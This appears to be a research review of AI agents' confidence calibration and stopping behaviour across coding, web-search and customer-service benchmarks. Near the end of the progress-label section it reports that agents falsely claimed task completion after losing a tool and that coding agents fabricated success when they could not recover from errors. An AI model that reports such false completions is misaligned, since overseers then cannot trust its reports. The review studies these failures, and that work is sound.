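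Barkan and colleagues switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could solve the exercise before estimating its chance of success. This probably made the models look worse, given how much reasoning improved their updating on coin flips and invented proteins. Barkan and colleagues also ran a step-by-step coding experiment that allowed reasoning and followed individual tasks from start to finish.

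The latest models in the contract experiment were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat. The closest newer evidence concerns forecasts of outside events. *OptimismBench* (2026) compares the probability a model gives to a good outcome with the probability it gives to the matching bad one, and 14 of 16 models leaned toward the good outcome. The other two, both Anthropic frontier models, leaned toward the bad one by 5 and 8 points. In the contract researchers' test without a record, overconfidence likewise shrank from one Claude model to the next, with no such trend among the GPT or Llama models. But a model can be pessimistic about world events and still overestimate the quality of its own code.

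### Fifty scored answers

A longer record with a stricter scoring rule might teach a model more. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE*, adapted the credence calibration game, an exercise in which players score points for well-judged confidence. The model answers 50 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions and gives its confidence c in each answer. With four options per question, the score is:

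correct answer: 30 × log₂(4c)

wrong answer: 30 × log₂(4(1 − c)/3)

At 90% confidence, the model gains 55 points if it is right and loses 87 if it is wrong. At 99%, it gains 60 or loses 187. Under this rule, a model's average score is highest when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is right 60% of the time averages about 12 points per question at 60% confidence and about −2 at 90%.

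The researchers placed the model's whole record before each new test question, including a running comparison of its confidence with its accuracy and the label "OVERCONFIDENT" when it applied. They tried this on four models and three sets of questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step.

| | Average calibration error (ECE) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.311 | 63.5% |
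| Record only | 0.279 | 62.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 0.166 | 77.8% |
| Both | 0.130 | 77.4% |

Showing models their record without letting them reason removed about a tenth of the calibration error. Reasoning alone removed much more, partly because it improved the answers, which brought accuracy closer to confidence without lowering confidence. Adding the record to reasoning removed a fifth of the remaining error, so models may use their history better when they can reason about it. The record alone had mixed effects on discrimination, raising AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B but lowering it for o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B.

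The models' small revisions may have been reasonable, because a poor score on trick questions about misconceptions is weak evidence about school arithmetic, one of the three test subjects. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) addresses this by choosing which part of the record to use. Its method finds past tasks that resemble the current one and on which the model stated similar confidence, then uses the share the model got right as the new estimate. If few past tasks are similar, the estimate moves toward the model's usual success rate at that level of confidence. An agent's harness could do this calculation in ordinary code instead of leaving it to the model.

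### When nobody announces the result

People become somewhat more realistic about their performance after a task, even if nobody tells them how they did. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with two chatbots in a drawing game like Pictionary. Each player guessed what five practice sketches showed and learned the answers, then predicted how many of the next 20 they would get right. After guessing those 20 without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

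| | Predicted before | Actual score | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (164) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT-4 (30 runs) | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (30 runs) | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |

The average person's estimate was off by 3.0 sketches before the task and 2.4 after it, while ChatGPT's error grew from 1.5 to 3.7. Gemini predicted that it would get 10 of the 20 sketches right, which was strange because, at its success rate of about 5%, it would usually have got all five practice sketches wrong. With a uniform prior, five straight failures imply a one in seven chance on each new sketch, or about 3 out of 20. Gemini then got about 1 right and raised its estimate.

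Cash and colleagues point out that people can draw on how a task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots presumably can't. Another possible reason for the rise is that each chatbot had 20 of its own guesses in its context by the end, and models tend to assign higher confidence to text that appears as their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a test in which models separately rated each of four competing answers. The ratings, which should add up to 100%, totaled between 135% and 243% when the user had supplied the answers, and between 198% and 315% when the same kind of answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Oppenheimer told Bittel, in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that a chatbot might do better after thousands or millions of trials, though the 50 scored rounds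 of the credence game gave only modest gains.

Debates produce a similar rise. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of three speeches, each model privately estimated its chance of winning. The average estimate rose from 73% to 78% and then to 83%. Since only one side can win, the two sides' estimates should average 50%. In 62% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50% to 57%.

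Some of this may come from the set-up. The prompt called the number a bet and told models to think of it in dollars, which isn't quite the same as asking for a probability. Each model also gave its number right after its own speech, before it saw the opponent's speech for that round. A careful debater would allow for the unseen reply, but a model that judged only the text so far would rate its own side ahead every time. The length of the exchange can also matter. In the dialogues of *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence tracked the number of turns more than the evidence, mostly in one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

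*CRAwDAD* (2025) has two models argue over questions about cause and effect. It reports that a model's confidence didn't fall when it defended its answer against criticism, and usually rose considerably when it accepted its opponent's answer. The first result doesn't necessarily show a flaw, because a model that stands by its answer has presumably found the criticism weak.

In the contract experiment, where models were told the result of every attempt, Sonnet 3.5's estimated odds of success fell and GPT-4.1's held steady. In the drawing game and the debates, models were not told any results, and their estimates rose. The experiments differ in many other ways, but an agent that reads and edits code for a long time without running a test is, like the debaters, working without results. Its estimate could rise between failures and offset any decrease the failures caused.

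When Prasad and Nguyen told models to think about why they might win and why their opponent might, the average odds the models gave themselves of winning rose by 3 points over the debate, from 67% to 70%, instead of the usual 10 or 11. Their initial estimates were still 17 points too high.

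## Stated odds followed through coding and research tasks

In the contract experiment, every offer was a new task, but an agent that repairs one program or searches for one answer keeps gathering evidence about a single outcome, so it has more reason to revise its odds. Three groups of researchers have recorded stated odds during such tasks, and their results conflict. In one study, several models raised their odds as the work went on. In another, all three models tested lowered theirs. In the third, the stated odds were poor predictors of the outcome until the last step.

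### Rising odds on software repairs

Barkan and colleagues gave ten models, counting GPT-5.1 with and without reasoning as two, 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. After every tool call, they asked the model for its odds of success. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average as it worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents learned more about each task.

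The budget of 70 calls rarely ran out, so agents had little reason to lower their odds just because they were using up calls. They also had no good reason to raise them on average, because a calibrated forecaster's average estimate stays at the base rate. The Sonnet models' odds started too high and then rose further.

The Sonnet models' ability to tell successes from failures improved at first, then fell below where it had started. Barkan and colleagues explain that the models became confident quickly on tasks they went on to solve and slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Some invented averages illustrate the effect.

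| | First call | After a few calls | Late in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean odds, runs that succeed | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Mean odds, runs that fail | 68% | 72% | 88% |
| Gap | 7 points | 18 points | 4 points |

The second row is the clearest sign of faulty revision, because a calibrated forecaster's mean on runs that fail never rises.

After each agent submitted its repair, the researchers asked again how likely it was to be correct. Several Sonnet models ranked their runs much more accurately in this last answer than they had just before. The question gave them no new evidence about the repair, so they apparently already had information that could have improved their earlier estimates but hadn't used it.

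The OpenAI models did somewhat better. All of them got better at separating successes from failures as they worked, except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. Only four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, ranked their runs significantly better after submitting than after the first call. The models that reasoned before answering were no better than the others at estimating their odds, and some were worse.

### Falling odds on harder repairs

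Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set in which the average repair changes 107 lines across four files. They collected the three mid-run estimates from a separate copy of the model. They also collected one estimate before the run, from a copy that saw only the task and the code, and one after the run, from a copy that saw the finished repair.

| | Before the run | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | Finished repair | Actual success |
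|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Kaddour and colleagues call the decline in estimates during a run "cold feet". The estimates fell in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but by almost the same amount whether the run went on to succeed or fail. At every checkpoint, the average estimates for successful and failed runs were within 5 points of each other. Claude's estimates even fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points).

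The falling estimates reduced overconfidence. GPT's overconfidence fell from 32 points at the first checkpoint to 12 at the third, and its calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.19. But its AUROC, which measures how well the estimates separate successes from failures, stayed at about 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Claude's AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. A harness that stopped Claude's runs when the late estimate was low would have stopped runs headed for success about as often as runs headed for failure.

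Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. But it succeeded on only 22 tasks, so the margin of error is roughly 0.14 either way.

The estimates for finished repairs make the decline harder to interpret. If the assessors had been calibrated, their average estimate would have matched the actual success rate at every stage, but Claude's average fell 47 points by the third checkpoint and rose 44 once the repair was complete. The mid-run assessors may have marked work down for being unfinished, and the final ones seem to have overrated code that looked right. In one task involving a dark-mode setting in a web browser, the assessor that saw only the task gave 45% because the agent might not know the setting's exact name. The assessor that saw the finished code found its logic sound and gave 82%, but the repair failed.

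### Why the odds rose in one study and fell in the other

The two coding studies differ in too many ways for any single comparison to explain why their results conflict, but some explanations fit better than others.

Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself for the odds of success, while Kaddour and colleagues asked another copy of the model. An agent may overrate its own work, since models tend to be more confident in text presented as their own. But an outside view isn't enough to lower the stated odds, because outside assessors of finished repairs were still very optimistic.

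The wording of the prompts probably matters more. Barkan and colleagues asked only for the likelihood of success, whereas the mid-run prompt mentioned signs of confusion, which build up as a run goes on. But even the instruction to look for bugs lowered average estimates of finished repairs by at most 15 points, while Claude's mid-run average fell by 41 points, so the prompt may explain part of the fall but probably not all of it.

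Much of the conflict may come from when each study measures the agent's estimate. Suppose an agent reports 70% at its first call, drops to 50% while its tests fail, and reports 85% at call 30, when it decides the repair is done. Kaddour and colleagues' third checkpoint would fall at about call 22 and record 50%. Barkan and colleagues' average, which carries forward the last estimate from each finished run, would count 85% from call 30 to call 70. The same run would therefore count as a fall in the first method and a rise in the second. Because agents submit at different times, a sudden jump at the end of each run would also look like a slow climb in the average.

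Differences between model families don't explain the results, since Claude models had the clearest rise in one study and the steepest fall in the other. But the versions differed, as Kaddour and colleagues tested Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, while the latest models Barkan and colleagues tested were Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. Assessors that start at 64% or more on tasks with a success rate of 22% to 35% should see many signs of failure and lower their estimates. On SWE-bench Verified, where one vendor has reported 76% success, a similar opening estimate might need little correction. The difference in difficulty could explain why estimates fell on the harder tasks, but not why the Sonnet models, which were already too optimistic on the easier ones, became more so.

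An experiment could distinguish between most of these explanations by asking both questions in forked copies of the same runs, with and without the line about confusion. It would ask them just before submission as well as at fixed points.

### Odds that separate only at the end

Li and colleagues tested five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on three sets of research questions. BrowseComp contains questions about facts that take persistent searching to find, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level academic questions. The agents could search the web and read pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. Each model tried each of the 646 questions eight times, for about 26,000 runs in all.

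At the end of a run, stated confidence predicted success well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure tested exceeded 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. Adding token probabilities to stated confidence didn't improve the predictions. Final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in runs that ended with a correct answer, and 6 points below it in runs that ended with a wrong one.

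The agents were also far too optimistic. At the halfway point their mean confidence was 77%, while their success rate was 31%. By the end, mean confidence had fallen to 65%. That fall is hard to reconcile with the changes of +15 and −6, which nearly cancel when about a third of runs succeed. The fall is measured from the halfway point, while those changes are measured from the average over the first 70% of the run. The two analyses may also cover different runs.

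A bigger problem is that, under the main prompt, agents gave their confidence that "this step will yield high-value, relevant information", not their chance of answering the question correctly. An agent could rightly expect its next search to find a useful page and still be unlikely to answer the question correctly. By the last step, finding relevant information is nearly the same as having the right answer, which may explain some of the late improvement.

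Li and colleagues also tried two alternative prompts with one model, this time about the final answer, and found the same pattern. But both prompts were about continuing along the current path, so an agent at a dead end should have given low odds even if it was likely to find a better path later.

The main prompt also told agents to state a confidence below 50% if similar earlier calls had failed to produce anything valuable. Their mean confidence was 77% halfway through a set of mostly unsuccessful runs, which suggests that they rarely applied this advice or rarely regarded their earlier calls as similar failures.

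### Path switching

Li and colleagues attribute the weak early predictions to *path switching*, in which an agent abandons one direction of search for another during a run. In their example, the agent has to identify a school headmaster of the 1940s to 1960s who taught a future Nobel laureate and became an ambassador in the 1970s (Francis L. Bartels).

| Step | What the agent did | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
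| 1 | Searched for a headmaster who became an ambassador | 70% |
| 2 | Reworded the same search | 65% |
| 3 | Switched to headmasters whose students won a Nobel Prize | 60% |
| 4 | Switched again, combining the laureate, the headmaster and the ambassador | 55% |
| 5 | Opened the Wikipedia page on Bartels | 85% |
| 6 | Searched for Nobel laureates from Bartels's school | 90% |
| 7 | Opened a page to confirm the answer | 95% |

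The agent's confidence was lowest at step 4, when it ran the search that led to the answer. A harness that ended runs when confidence fell below 60% would have stopped it there.

The agents often switched approaches. A search of their text for phrases such as "let me try a different approach" found at least one switch in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. The figures were 70% and 4.7 for the Chinese questions and 37% and 1.3 for the exam. A check against 200 hand-labelled runs showed that the search missed about a quarter of switches and almost never reported a false one.

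Confidence had little relation to the outcome before an agent's last switch, but a much stronger one afterwards. For GLM-4.7, one of the five models, AUROC on BrowseComp between the step before the last switch and five steps after it rose from 0.49 to 0.74 on hard questions, from 0.54 to 0.82 on medium ones and from 0.57 to 0.77 on easy ones. Differences in difficulty therefore don't explain the pattern. But the steps after the last switch are also later in the run, and an agent often stops switching because it has found the answer. The improvement might come from having good evidence rather than from the switch itself.

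If path switching is the cause, confidence should predict success better on tasks where changing direction is harder. Li and colleagues tested three of the models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks in which each action can leave lasting changes on the computer. Switches appeared in only half of the runs, and the halfway AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.78, clearly higher than on the research tasks. Some of this difference could reflect a wider spread of difficulty among the tasks. Early confidence also does not predict success well in coding generally. Kaddour and colleagues' halfway AUROC was 0.51 to 0.64, though their estimates came from a separate assessor.

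### Restarting on final confidence

Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and restarting it if its final confidence is low, because confidence is most informative at the end of a run. They give the accuracy of two cut-offs, applied halfway through the run and at the end. We can use their averages to estimate how each rule would affect 100 runs, of which 62 would fail and 38 would succeed.

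| Rule | Failures caught | Successes flagged by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway, confidence below 80% | 38 | 18 |
| Halfway, confidence below 90% | 60 | 33 |
| At the end, confidence below 80% | 29 | 2 |
| At the end, confidence below 90% | 47 | 6 |

The 80% cut-off, applied at the halfway point, would interrupt nearly half of the runs that were going to succeed. The 90% cut-off, applied at the end, would catch three quarters of the failures and send back only about one in six successful runs.

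The researchers then compared two existing methods on two models and all three benchmarks. One made the agent pause and rethink whenever its confidence dropped below 80% mid-run. The other let the agent answer, then restarted it from scratch if its final confidence was below 90% and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For the same average number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy in every case, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers allowed more restarts, up to ten runs in total.

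This is good evidence for restarting over rethinking, but weaker evidence about when to restart. The experiment didn't test abandoning a run halfway and starting again, which would save the second half of each abandoned run. Suppose a fresh run succeeds on 20% of the questions that the first run fails and 80% of those it gets right. Restarting at the end, with the 90% cut-off, would add about 8 correct answers and take 53 extra runs. Restarting halfway, with the 80% cut-off, would add 4 and take 28, so the gain per extra run is nearly equal. If a fresh run repeats an earlier success only 70% of the time, restarting at the end is clearly better, because restarting halfway abandons so many runs that would have succeeded.

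The comparison also had no version that restarted runs at random, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the confidence estimates rather than from having several tries.

Finishing a run first is safest when a failed run does no damage. A web search leaves nothing behind, so a second run starts where the first did. A coding agent may have changed files or installed software, so the harness would need to restore the computer before each restart.

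### What a count of failures would add

None of the three studies reports odds by the number of failures so far. Barkan and colleagues report estimates by tool call, and the other two studies report them by the share of the run completed. A tool call can be a failed test, a successful test or just a file read. Claude Opus 4.5's drop from 58% to 17% therefore doesn't show how much the model lowered its estimate after a first failed test, or whether a fifth failure had any further effect. Barkan and colleagues' design comes closest to measuring this, since it has an estimate after every call. Anyone with the full records could pick out the failed tests and compare the odds before and after each one.

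A first failure should often lower an agent's odds of success only modestly. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of coding agents that work through a command line, found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Even if every failed run also contained an error, learning that a run has had one would multiply the odds of success by only 0.71. An agent that gave itself a 50% chance should then lower it to about 42%. Later failures may lower the odds much more, but the 71% figure doesn't show by how much.

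Li and colleagues ran a small experiment that comes closer to counting failures. They used a newer model, GLM-5.1, to monitor GLM-4.7's runs on BrowseComp for signs of trouble, such as repeated unsuccessful searches. They gave GLM-5.1 only the steps taken so far.

| Share of run completed | AUROC of the agent's confidence | AUROC of repeated failed searches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.56 | 0.68 |
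| 70% | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 100% | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Until the last stretch, repeated failure predicted the outcome better than the agent's own confidence did. The failed searches were in the agent's context, but it apparently didn't use them fully. Run length may inflate repeated failure's advantage as a predictor, because the halfway point of a long run comes after more searches, and long runs may fail more often. Comparing runs at the same step number would remove this effect.

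Lin and colleagues tracked four models for up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. They also found overconfidence late in runs that didn't show up when they averaged all the checkpoints together. Repeated failures tend to build up in those late steps, so an agent's overall calibration can look acceptable even if its odds are badly wrong when it has to decide whether to give up.

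### Reporting progress instead of odds

Estimating the odds of success is harder than knowing what has been done so far. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested the simpler skill on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent helps a simulated customer. They told agents to end every message to the customer with one of four labels:

- still gathering information
- ready to act, with nothing changed yet
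- something changed, but the task unfinished
- completed

A program then worked out the correct label from the state of the simulated phone and account. Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecom tasks usually left the label out. The results for four OpenAI models, in order of release, show how the errors have changed.

| | Correct while the task was under way | Correct once it was complete |
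|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 48% |

The last two models often or always put the label inside a data format that the scoring program rejected, but these figures don't count that as an error. In the five models that did worst in the middle of the task, 82% to 90% of the wrong labels named a stage that comes before any change is made. Some of these errors may come from the wording, since an agent that has fixed one fault and is about to fix another could reasonably call itself "ready". The errors were concentrated in tasks with several faults, which fits this explanation.

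Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in two other new models. Claude Opus 5 was correct 95% of the time during the task and 64% at the end, while Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 74% to 64%. All three of the newest models erred at the end by calling finished tasks unfinished, possibly out of caution about the customer's view. GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer had given some sign that the problem was solved, in 42 opportunities that exclude tasks ending in a transfer to a human.

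These models therefore seem able to follow the state of a task much better than GPT-4.1 or GPT-5.5 could, which is necessary for noticing that repeated attempts have changed nothing. The odds of success they state could still be inaccurate. No published study seems to have tracked those odds through whole tasks in GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or any newer model.

A second experiment suggests agents may falsely report finishing a task they can no longer continue. In scripted conversations, Wang and colleagues took away the tool needed for the next step and assigned that step to another system. Across nine models, mostly older than GPT-6 Astra, false reports of completion rose from 6% to 64%. Because both conditions changed together, the experiment doesn't show the effect of losing the tool alone, and an agent could fairly think its part was over once another system had taken the rest. But *Failure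 as a Process* reports that coding agents also commonly fabricated success when they couldn't recover from an error. An agent that does this can stop retrying without ever reporting low odds.

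## Whether agents stop when their tool keeps failing

The coding and research studies recorded the odds of success that agents gave but didn't count the agents' failures. Zhang and colleagues did both, using the search tool with six failure patterns described earlier. After every result, they recorded whether the agent found it useful, what odds it gave and whether it searched again.

The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, including the two it needed. An agent had eight actions and could use each one to search the library, look up the next sentence containing a keyword, or finish with an answer. When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from another question's library, with no error message. Unlike a coding agent that gets stuck, the agent could always stop and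 guess from memory.

The basic prompt didn't mention the eight-action limit or that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Without this information, an agent had some reason to keep searching, so the researchers also tested prompts that included both facts.

### Useless results, then another search

The agents recognised that a permanently failing source was no help, calling its results useless 97% to 100% of the time on forked copies of their conversations. When a paragraph with the needed facts first appeared, four of five models called it useful 77% to 98% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time, so they weren't simply calling everything useless.

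After five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions.

| Agent | Questions with five useless results in a row | Answered after that |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |

The other two were Claude Sonnet 5, which stopped much more often, and Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to search, with rewards for correct answers. Search-R1 answered 29 of 165 such questions, but it also called 89% of genuine results useless, so its judgments provide little information.

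Asking on a copy didn't create this pattern. Llama answered on only 1 of 266 questions after dismissing five results in a row in its own reasoning, and Qwen3-8B did so on only 1 of 287.

The agents would have done better to stop and answer. When the researchers made Claude Haiku 4.5 answer after its fifth useless result, it got 114 of the 284 questions right. The three smallest models succeeded 15% to 17% of the time when they answered at that point, compared with 0.5% to 6.5% when they carried on. Carrying on also took about 2.5 more tool calls.

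The harm from not stopping was clearest on FEVER, a set of claims that an agent must mark as supported or refuted. With a failing source, Llama got 0.7% right because it hardly ever answered, while a coin toss would get half right. When the harness made it answer after five useless results, it got 61% right.

Unrelated paragraphs are easy to dismiss, so the researchers also tested paragraphs that were on the question's topic but lacked the needed facts. The models called these useless 84% to 97% of the time, and after five in a row they stopped and answered on 2% to 23% of questions. They stopped somewhat more often than with unrelated paragraphs, where the failure was easier to spot, but still not often.

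### Stated odds against an ideal observer

An agent can know that five results were useless and still expect the sixth to help. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked the three smallest models their two forked questions, one about the odds of success if the agent continued and one about the odds if it answered at once. They compared the odds for continuing with the estimate of an ideal observer, a calculation that starts by treating four failure patterns as equally likely and updates their probabilities as useless results come in. The estimate is the average of the agent's actual success rates under the four patterns, weighted by those probabilities.

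Qwen3-8B succeeded on 60% of questions when the source worked, 54% when it recovered after two failures, 12% when it kept returning on-topic but unhelpful paragraphs, and 1% when it kept returning unrelated ones. A simplified version of this setup shows how fast the odds of success should fall. It assumes that the agent can always tell a useful result from a useless one, and that a working source never returns a useless one.

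| Useless results so far | Patterns still possible | Chance of success if it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four | 32% |
| 2 | Recovery after two failures, and both permanent failures | 22% |
| 3 | Both permanent failures | 6% |

The real observer's estimate falls more gradually because working sources also return some useless results. This estimate is a reference point, not the best possible forecast, because the agents didn't know the list of patterns.

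The three models made different errors on the failing source. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chance of success if it continued. Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chance if it answered at once, and Llama underestimated its own chance if it did so. Answering at once would have succeeded 14% to 19% of the time, while the runs that continued succeeded on at most 4% of questions.

Qwen3-8B's and Llama's errors both favour more searching. Qwen2.5-7B's error favours stopping, so poor odds can't explain why it searched on.

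The models also often did not act on their own odds. Llama answered at 32 of the 595 points where its odds made answering the better choice, and Qwen2.5-7B did so at 267 of 2,443. These counts cover both kinds of permanent failure.

But Llama made nearly eight calls per question on the failing source, which implies at least 3,000 decision points in total, so the 595 where its odds favoured answering are fewer than one in five. At the others, its poor odds favoured searching again, and it mostly did. By contrast, Qwen2.5-7B's odds favoured answering at three quarters or more of its decision points, by a similar rough count, yet it usually searched again. The researchers give no such count for Qwen3-8B.

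The analysis of these odds was descriptive and tested no prediction registered in advance. Answering also ends a run, so if Llama had followed its odds even once per question, many of its runs would have been much shorter.

### Comparing runs at the same step

Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of useless results from that of elapsed time by comparing two groups of runs at the same step. In one group, the agent had judged every result useless. In the other, it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current streak of useless results was shorter. Their *time-matched contrast* is the share of agents that answer in the first group minus the share in the second, averaged over the third to sixth results.

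Suppose three invented agents have each seen five results, in 100 runs of each kind.

| What the agent responds to | Answers after five useless results | Answers when the second result was useful | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The streak of useless results | 30 | 10 | +0.20 |
| The step number | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Useful facts found earlier | 5 | 15 | −0.10 |

All four open models had slightly negative contrasts, from −0.02 for Llama to −0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B. This isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent that has found one of the two facts it needs has a better chance of guessing the answer and may sensibly answer sooner.

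To allow for this, the researchers fitted a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an agent stops at each step, given that it hasn't stopped yet:

chance of answering = step effect + pattern effect + β × (useless results in a row) + γ × (1 if an earlier result was useful)

Here β is the effect of one more useless result in a row on the probability that the agent answers, and γ is the effect of having found something useful. For example, if only the second of five results was useful in one run and only the fourth in another, both agents have found something, but the first has since had three useless results and the second has had one. If β is 0.15, the first agent is 30 percentage points more likely to answer. For the three smallest models, β was between −0.02 and −0.01, so more useless results had almost no effect on whether they answered.

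The researchers chose this comparison after seeing some results, so they fixed 19 predictions before repeating the test on 300 new questions, and all 19 held.

### What agents did when told more

Zhang and colleagues then added information to the prompt to test whether agents kept searching because they lacked it. The table gives the time-matched contrast for each addition. Positive numbers mean that stopping followed the streak of useless results.

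| Added to the basic prompt | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, the budget and a countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a rule to stop after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Permission, the budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
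| A running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | Not run |

Permission changed Qwen3-8B the most. Its success on the failing source rose from 1% to 20%, but it also gave up on sources that were about to recover. When the source recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any genuine result, and its success fell from 50% to 37%.

Stating the budget made the three smallest models often wait until their last action to answer. Between 51% and 79% of their answers on the failing source came at the eighth action, the last one allowed. When the researchers doubled the budget, those answers moved to the sixteenth action and the number of calls roughly doubled, but the success rate didn't improve. Waiting is sensible if extra searches carry no penalty and the source might recover, so this result alone doesn't show poor judgment.

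Models had a reason to stop early in this test, because each search deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1. A search was worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. When the source kept failing, the three smallest models still gave most of their answers at the last allowed action. As in the earlier tests with penalties for wrong answers, telling a model how it would be scored didn't reliably change what it did.

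Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted very differently to the price. It answered 98.5% of failing-source questions, and its success over all six patterns rose from 52% to 66%, above the 61% it reached when the harness forced it to stop. Part of that gain came from technical fixes to how the researchers read its replies. Its contrast stayed near zero (+0.01), so the streak of failures wasn't causing it to stop, but in practice the prompt had solved most of the problem.

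Losing track of failures was not the agents' only problem. At every step, they saw their own judgment and a running count of useless results in a row, and had to weigh continuing against answering. Even so, only Qwen2.5-7B's success rate rose much, from 19% to 36%, and it did so by answering early with whatever it had found.

Reasoning before each action had a similar effect on Qwen3-32B. With it, the model answered 97% of the questions with a failing source, up from 11%. But when the source recovered after two failures, the model answered 47% of questions before getting any genuine result. Its average success over four patterns still rose, from 46% to 54%, because on this task answering too early reduced success less than never answering did.

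In another version, agents could leave the failing tool without guessing, by switching to a backup search of an intact copy of the library. The researchers told them to switch when the main search wasn't helping. Qwen3-32B had switched by its fourth action on 95% of failing-source questions and Qwen3-8B on 73%, mostly after the first useless result. Llama had switched on only 17%, and its success rate was 5%, compared with 50% when the main search worked. Llama's low confidence in its own memory can't explain this, because the backup would have provided the facts.

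### When the harness decides

The researchers also tested an enforced rule that took the decision to stop away from the agent. The harness checks whether each result was useful, and after five useless results in a row, it blocks further searches and tells the agent to answer. The contrast then rose to between +0.33 and +0.40. It had to rise because a program was stopping the run on that basis, so the real test was whether the rule raised success.

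| Success over all six patterns | Basic prompt | Budget stated | Enforced rule | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19% | 33% | 24% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% | 31% | 33% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45% | 46% | 47% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 58% | 57% | 58% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | Not run | 60% | Not run |

The rule helped every model in the table, but for most of the open models, telling them their budget helped about as much or more. The rule's main advantage over a stated budget is that models make fewer calls. With 16 actions available, Llama made 14.4 calls per question with a failing source when it knew its budget and 5.2 under the rule.

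Asking the agent an extra question after each result also adds work. A simple keyword search can instead find the agent's judgment of the result in its reasoning, and this worked about as well for the three open models that usually state one. A crude test that calls a result useless if it contains few words from the original question also worked about as well. The harness therefore doesn't need the agent's judgment, at least when failures are as obvious as an unrelated paragraph.

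A limit of five failures was right only for these faults, which either cleared after at most three failures or never cleared. When Zhang and colleagues made the source recover after five failures, the rule stopped agents just before the tool began to work. Qwen3-8B's success rate fell from 41% to 20%, and Qwen3-32B's from 43% to 29%. Setting such a limit therefore requires knowing how long the tool's faults usually last.

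### Claude Sonnet 5

Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent whose stopping partly followed the evidence without any help. It gave an answer on 69 of 100 questions with a failing source. It answered at the next step 4% of the time after one or two failed results in a row, and 23% of the time after four or five. At the same step, it answered 12 percentage points more often when the source had failed from the start than when it had failed only from the third result.

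Sonnet 5 still searched too long on many questions. Unaided, it ran out of actions on 29 of the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect. Forcing it to answer raised its success rate on the failing source from 40% to 51%.

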